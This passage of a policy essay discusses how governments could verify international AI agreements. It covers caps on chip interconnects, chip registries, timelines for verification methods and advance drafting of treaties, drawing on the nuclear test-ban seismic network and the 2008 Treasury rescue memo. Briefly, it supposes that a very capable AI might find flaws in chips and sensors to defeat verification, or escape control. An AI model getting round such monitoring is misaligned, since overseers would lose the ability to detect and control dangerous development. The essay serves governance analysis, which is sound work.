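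One way to build this is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, the groups constantly exchange large updates to the model, but when a finished model answers questions, each group only has to receive and send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example based on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model:

| Traffic in or out of one group of chips | Amount per second |
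|---|---|
| Updates in ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Updates with the best methods for training across many sites | 13 megabytes |
| Text when the model answers questions | 85 kilobytes |
| Suggested cap | 125 kilobytes |

The cap is high enough for text, but it makes even the training methods that send the least data about a hundred times slower. Inspectors could enforce it by checking the cables and watching the cameras, without seeing any code. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a faster connection under supervision. Most work with images or video would exceed the cap.

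A cap on connections cannot enforce a very low limit on training. In the example, one group of 128 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would allow a lower limit. A stricter version would use a secure processor that lets a chip run only certified software, such as a particular model on a particular type of machine, but it would take longer to develop.

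Changes in how developers train models could also weaken the cap. If developers spend most of their compute using one model to generate training data for the next, much of the work will be inference, which the cap will hardly slow. Approved models could do AI research too. Conversion would therefore prevent today's kind of large training run, but people and AI systems could still look for better algorithms.

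### What sceptics doubt

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rightly objects that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for a treaty, including meters inside chips and ways to prove reliably what a training run did. The usual reply is that inspectors with enough access could do much of the verification today, but getting states to grant that access is a political problem. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that disputes over law and sovereignty may stop verification before its technical limits do.

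Hidden chips are a more fundamental problem, because checks on declared chips don't work against a project that nobody knows about. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would have to search for the old ones only once. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop AI from gaining a particular ability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepared defences. This aim is more modest than that of the MIRI draft, which might have to hold for decades.

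Defenders can also reply that the checks only have to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, and that combining weak methods raises the chance of detection. Two independent methods that each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²). The sceptic's best answer is that the methods may not be independent, since a state that can intimidate its engineers into lying to inspectors can probably also stop them from becoming whistleblowers.

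Governments might also misuse the power to inspect. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to operators that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would leave universities and small companies alone. This protection is sensible, but it would also exempt a 320-chip training run that breaks a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Governments that want a limit that low would have to accept more surveillance.

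Inspectors will also find things that look suspicious and turn out to be harmless. Baker and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation first, then investigating, demanding closer checks or a temporary shutdown, and only then imposing penalties. That order reduces the risk of a false accusation, but each step gives a state that is cheating more time.

The hardest objection to answer is that a very capable AI might find flaws in the chips and sensors that people had missed. The MIRI report concedes that its methods would be unlikely to withstand a superintelligence, so verification would have to begin before anyone built one.

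### How long the methods would take

Most of the estimates below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They are rough and are measured from the start of serious work.

| Method | Estimated time | What governments would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost ready | Agreed questions and protection for staff |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Analysts and follow-up visits |
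| Chip registry and inspections | Under 1 year | Access, and a search for existing chips |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Under 2 years | Staff and equipment at each site |
| Power sensors | Under 2 years | Mass production and temporary access to code |
| Slower connections between chips | Under 2 years | Adapted network equipment |
| Secure processor beside each chip | 1–3 years | A design both sides trust |
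| Re-running samples | 1–5 years | A data centre both sides trust |
| Location checks by chips | 2–4 years | Better protection of secret keys |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Time to replace older chips |
| Chips that can only run models | At least 2 years | A new design, then mass production |

Governments that reached a deal suddenly would therefore have to begin with inspectors, registries and satellites. They could have the slower methods ready sooner by funding research now, without committing to any agreement. The research would also help them regulate companies at home.

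A chip registry needs almost no new technology, but counting chips gets harder the longer governments wait. Factories produce more chips every year, and owners resell and move them without leaving a central record. Marsh adds that China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors at today's few key factories will see a smaller share of production.

An agreement to pause AI development may not last if chips continue to accumulate. In Gan's model, a pause freezes the most advanced AI while the supply of compute grows, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up. In one of his examples, cooperation can last for just under 19 months.

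Suppose that governments miss 5 per cent of the world's AI chips when they count them. If they started now, they would miss about a million. If they waited a year and the world's stock doubled, they would miss two million, and better algorithms would have cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of today's level. The missing chips could then support six times as many dangerous training runs as the million missed today.

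## Preparing drafts before governments want them: the nuclear test ban and the 2008 bank rescue

No government wants a strict AI agreement yet, but several researchers think preparation should start now. They argue that political will can appear suddenly, usually after a shock, and that leaders who must act within weeks will use whatever plans and tools already exist. Some of the equipment for checking an agreement would take years to build, so it would not be ready in time if work began only after the shock. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore urges American security officials to prepare for international agreements and to start building the capability to halt dangerous AI work.

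### Two versions of the argument

According to Forethought, William MacAskill is sure that many of the specifics of his proposal for an allied AGI project are wrong. But he thinks it is useful to work out the best version of such a project in advance, in case some event changes political sentiment and leaders move quickly.

The other version is Marsh's own, though most employees of the AI Futures Project tentatively agree with him. He argues that a small investment in verifying a deal would widen the bargaining range. In the earlier numerical example, the leader needed a share of at least 40/(1 − *q*), where *q* was the chance that the rival cheated successfully. At *q* = 0.5, the leader would accept only 80 or more out of 100. If better monitoring cut *q* to 0.2, the leader would accept 50 or more. Governments that saw almost no deal worth making might then see several, so preparation could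 create some of the political will needed for a deal.

Neither version requires the opportunity to be likely. In the same example, a deal leaves the two sides 100 to share and racing leaves them 40 between them, a difference of 60. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that serious talks begin, and preparation raises their chance of success from 20 to 50 per cent. Preparation is then worth

0.1 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8,

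or almost 2 per cent of everything at stake, which is far more than the research would cost. But a small harm would cancel the gain. If the drafts made a race 3 percentage points more likely, where there would otherwise have been a deal, they would lose 0.03 × 60 = 1.8.

### A convention called at the last moment

MacAskill has also proposed a way to create the opportunity. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a Forethought research note, he suggests that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI crosses a set threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI has crossed it, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics.

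He wants the threshold to come before AI threatens to escape control and before any country is far more powerful than the rest. Other states could then still put pressure on the leader, for example by refusing to supply equipment. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see what is coming and negotiators can use good AI advice.

During the month, the United States would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on limits to AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of AI systems that may be sentient, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say, to make the plan feasible.

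A declared threshold would turn gradual progress into an event that people can prepare for. MacAskill compares this preparation to drafting a new country's constitution, most of which is often ready before the constitutional convention meets. The United Nations Charter, another of his precedents, supports his point. Delegates finished it in two months in 1945, working from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before.

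One month is very short for so many treaties. American consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report in less than eight weeks in 1946, but the talks that followed failed, so fast writing does not guarantee agreement. Countries would also need to be able to verify the pause, and setting up a chip registry and inspections could take most of a year. Unless that work began long before the threshold was reached, each country would have to trust that the others had paused.

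Experts could disagree about whether the threshold had been reached. When Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems that improve their successors were starting to appear, some might have called the convention at once and others might have waited. A reader of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the panel could declare an explosion too early, or that governments could neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came. The reader added that some countries might promise more because they never expected to have to keep those promises. Such promises would be easier to obtain but less reliable.

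MacAskill concedes that the plan helps mainly if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years, and if the leader is more than a month ahead. He also accepts that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties, but hopes it would keep them anyway, or that the convention would put further AI development under international control.

### Seismologists without a treaty

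In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that seismic waves were the only way to detect a deep underground explosion. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British plan from that meeting for 160 to 170 listening posts, which were never built.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because governments doubted that seismologists could detect underground tests. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next thirty years. Seismologists later found that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed much better than negotiators thought necessary. Better evidence in 1963 might have removed one excuse for leaving underground tests out of the ban.

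After another meeting of experts in 1973, the young Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international monitoring system, although the conference was not negotiating a treaty at the time.

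By 1978 the group had a basic design for a network of more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it. Each station would immediately report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. This suited the telex links of the time, which carried about 80 bits a second.

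The group then tested the system in three worldwide trials, mostly on natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Participants | Data centres | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The first worldwide exchange of measurements |
| 1991 | About as many | The same three, and Canberra | Digital recordings and direct links between computers |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One, near Washington | Continuous data from the primary stations |

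Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that it met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and tested equipment. It had only two chairmen in twenty years. Its official status made it easier for governments to send experts and spend money, though its work did not commit any government to negotiate.

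When negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, the conference told its negotiators to take the group's work into account, in a mandate reprinted by the Acronym Institute. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by the Norwegian seismologists Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the negotiators relied heavily on that work during a "window of political opportunity". Two of the three had served in the group and may be inclined to praise it, but the treaty's monitoring network does follow the 1978 design.

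Governments had confined the group to seismology for political reasons, so it could not prepare the treaty's other monitoring methods, which detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material. The negotiators included these methods anyway and used the seismic network as a model. Dahlman notes that low-frequency sound monitoring and the detection of radioactive gases were then still in their infancy. This suggests that negotiators could have written a treaty without the group, but that a working monitoring system would have taken longer.

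The last trial was already running when the United Nations adopted the test ban treaty in September 1996, by 158 votes to 3. The trial's data centre kept operating until 2000 and passed its software to the treaty's centre in Vienna. According to Console, many members of the group continued there as staff or national delegates.

### What better monitoring could not change

The group did not create the political will for a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held separate talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed to agree, even though the group's first design was available for most of that time. The opportunity came only when the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and the United States stopped testing two years later.

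The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted against it in 1999. According to Corden, verification was only part of the problem there, because the United States also had to be confident that its weapons would remain reliable without tests. *Unfinished Business*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes the long delay to political and institutional obstacles, which more seismic stations could not remove.

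The preparatory work still had lasting value. The network detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Ringdal and colleagues think the treaty has established an international norm against testing, even though it is not yet legally binding.

Similar advance work on AI agreements would be harder. Earthquakes gave the seismologists a constant supply of practice signals, and other countries can detect the waves from an explosion without permission. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad, and checking one may expose commercial and military secrets. The group also had twenty years, in which it ran three worldwide trials, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 would not have time for that.

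The way the group was organised may be easier to copy. VERTIC (2019), a London verification organisation, used it as the model for a proposed group of experts on nuclear disarmament. The US–China AI dialogue could set up a similar group to test power sensors or chip counts at a few volunteer data centres, without either government having to promise a treaty first.

### A memo for a banking crisis

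In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a plan for a much worse crisis. They called it "Break the Glass", like the instruction on a fire alarm. They mainly proposed that the Treasury buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks through auctions. They also listed alternatives, including insuring the assets, refinancing people's mortgages, and putting government money into banks in return for shares.

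The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, did not expect Congress to grant these powers before a crisis, so he did not ask for them. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Congress passed a revised law on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's failure.

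The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which the government had presented mainly as a way to buy bad assets from banks. The law's stated aims were broader and included restoring financial stability, preserving home ownership and protecting taxpayers. It also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if this was necessary for stability.

The Treasury soon relied on that clause. Banks needed help before officials could design auctions for thousands of different securities, and Britain had just announced it would put capital into its own banks. On 14 October Paulson announced that the Treasury would spend up to $250 billion on bank shares, half of it on nine large institutions. A month later he abandoned the plan to buy bad assets. In December, after the Senate failed to pass a separate rescue for carmakers, President Bush promised General Motors and Chrysler up to $17.4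 billion from the same programme. The main scheme to help homeowners did not begin until 2009.

Because of the advance work, the Treasury had a plan to take to Congress, and a few officials already understood the choices. The memo also contained the option the Treasury eventually used. But it did not provide working auctions or make legislators more willing to pay for a rescue. The request to Congress that grew out of the memo would also have prevented courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress added an inspector general, an oversight panel and payment in instalments.

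The Treasury had enough flexibility to correct a poor plan within days, but also to give the money to carmakers after Congress had failed to approve a rescue for them. Similarly, if an emergency AI law let the government control large data centres to enforce a pause, a later president might use the same powers to start a national AGI programme. A draft would need to say which uses are forbidden, when the powers expire, and who can stop the government from extending them.

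### Building a way out into a national programme

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* applies advance preparation to the programme itself. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. If it does, she wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race and turning to an international agreement.

An agreement would need verification, so she proposes a separate project on it in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Her main candidate is Sandia National Laboratories, which already studies remote sensing and verification. The team would look for ways to detect secret data centres and unauthorised training runs, and to build controls into chips. The government could bring in Nvidia's engineers through a defence contract and use the Defense Production Act to give the work priority.

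She would place this team outside the core AGI project. Verification technology is less sensitive than the models themselves, so its staff would need less strict security clearances and could work with foreign experts. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions for a treaty that both countries had signed in 1974 but did not ratify until 1990.

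To turn to an agreement, a project would also have to be able to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff briefly halt a training run by contacting one designated person. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would make the final decision. The project would need a supermajority of the board to begin training a major model, use it internally, or give it wider access to other systems. If the technical teams could not show that the next step was safe, the project would have to wait.

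An office would follow China's progress and prepare detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights, and an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate their rival's progress to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had encouraged them to take too many risks.

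These are sensible precautions, but the option to stop may not be usable in practice. The board could halt development, but the president and the wider government would still decide whether to negotiate. A president who had spent heavily on winning the race might well accept a month's pause and then overrule or replace the board. The verification team would also compete for money with a project that had promised quick results. Congress could protect the board and the verification team by fixing the board members' terms and the team's budget in the law that creates the programme, since it would probably have less influence once the programme was under way.

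### What to prepare and what to leave open

Work on instruments should start earliest, because they take the longest to build and would be useful under many different treaties. A chip registry could support a cap on training runs, a complete halt or an allied project. The seismologists' basic design also outlasted its first equipment. By 2025 the network carried 36 gigabytes of data a day, more than ten thousand times as much as in the 1991 trial.

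Definitions take less work to prepare, and governments may need them at short notice. The United States and China announced their incident channel without publicly saying which incidents would justify a call. If officials had had a tested list, they could have attached it to the announcement. Negotiators will also need rules for counting the compute in a training run that is spread over many sites or uses data generated by another model.

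Inspectors learn best by doing the work. Analysts who had trained during the last seismic trial later supported the treaty's own data centre. For AI, Marsh suggests a reserve of specialists whom the US government could call on in an emergency under the Defense Production Act. He also wants officials and independent experts from the United States and China to keep talking. People who have worked together for years are less likely to mistake a technical problem for a trick, although such contacts can't settle a conflict of interests.

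Membership, shares and thresholds are much less likely to survive, because they depend on who is powerful when the talks begin. MacAskill's nine founding members do not include China, but the 2026 talks were between China and the United States. His 52 per cent share for the United States reflects its present dominance. His limit on training runs will also become too loose as algorithms improve.

A draft can still help with such questions by showing the consequences of each choice, such as how many hidden chips it would take to break each limit, or which countries could block a decision under each division of votes. The 2008 memo was useful partly because it described several options, and the Treasury switched to another when its first choice proved too slow. Some questions cannot stay open for long, though. The hardest for a draft to answer is who should take the first risk, the issue over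 which the 1946 talks failed.

### The case against drafting early

Drafts about AI quickly become outdated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), itself a draft treaty, noted that few people had tried to write concrete proposals. Three years later there were several, but the technology had also changed. A device designed for today's chips may not fit the next generation. Treaties already in use can become outdated too, and Dahlman warns of this for monitoring systems whose details are fixed by treaty. Drafters can put numbers and equipment in annexes that experts may revise, as long as the parties agree who appoints the experts. Drafts are therefore still worth writing, though their designs need regular testing.

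A more serious danger is that a detailed plan makes a centralised project more likely. Officials looking for a quick response could adopt the organisation chart from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and leave out the independent board. Inspectors could use a chip registry to locate chips, but so could a government that wanted to seize them. Some of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, so they have reason to worry about a draft that makes it easier. Work on sensors and definitions carries less of this risk than a complete plan for a state laboratory. Marsh similarly thinks preparing to verify a deal has few drawbacks whether or not governments end up racing, but he is wary of laws that would help the United States consolidate chips to increase its lead.

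Rivals may also see a draft as a ploy. Moscow suspected that the Baruch Plan would lock in American dominance, and some American analysts already think Beijing supports arms control because it intends to cheat. Most of the detailed AI drafts come from American or British organisations, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why MacAskill's draft gives the United States a majority. The Group of Scientific Experts reduced such suspicion by choosing Swedish chairmen, admitting experts from both sides, and putting one of its first data centres in Moscow. An AI group would need Chinese engineers to help choose the tests, rather than just approve the results.

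Finally, drafting may take effort away from persuading governments to act. MacAskill considers the objection that a convention is pointless because leaders who see an intelligence explosion coming will negotiate without his plan, and leaders who don't will ignore it. He replies that advocates can change how many leaders see it coming. This is a good defence of advocacy, but it doesn't show that drafting a treaty is the best way to advocate. In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to bring about the incident channel than any draft did.

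Besides his work on verification, Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with the power to summon the heads of AI companies and hear classified evidence. Persuading politicians mostly wouldn't compete with building verification instruments, since an engineer who designs tamper-proof sensors is seldom the best person to persuade a senator. It competes more directly with writing treaties, because the same small group of policy researchers would do both. Several full drafts already exist, so writing another is probably less useful than building a working sensor or helping a senator understand why it matters.
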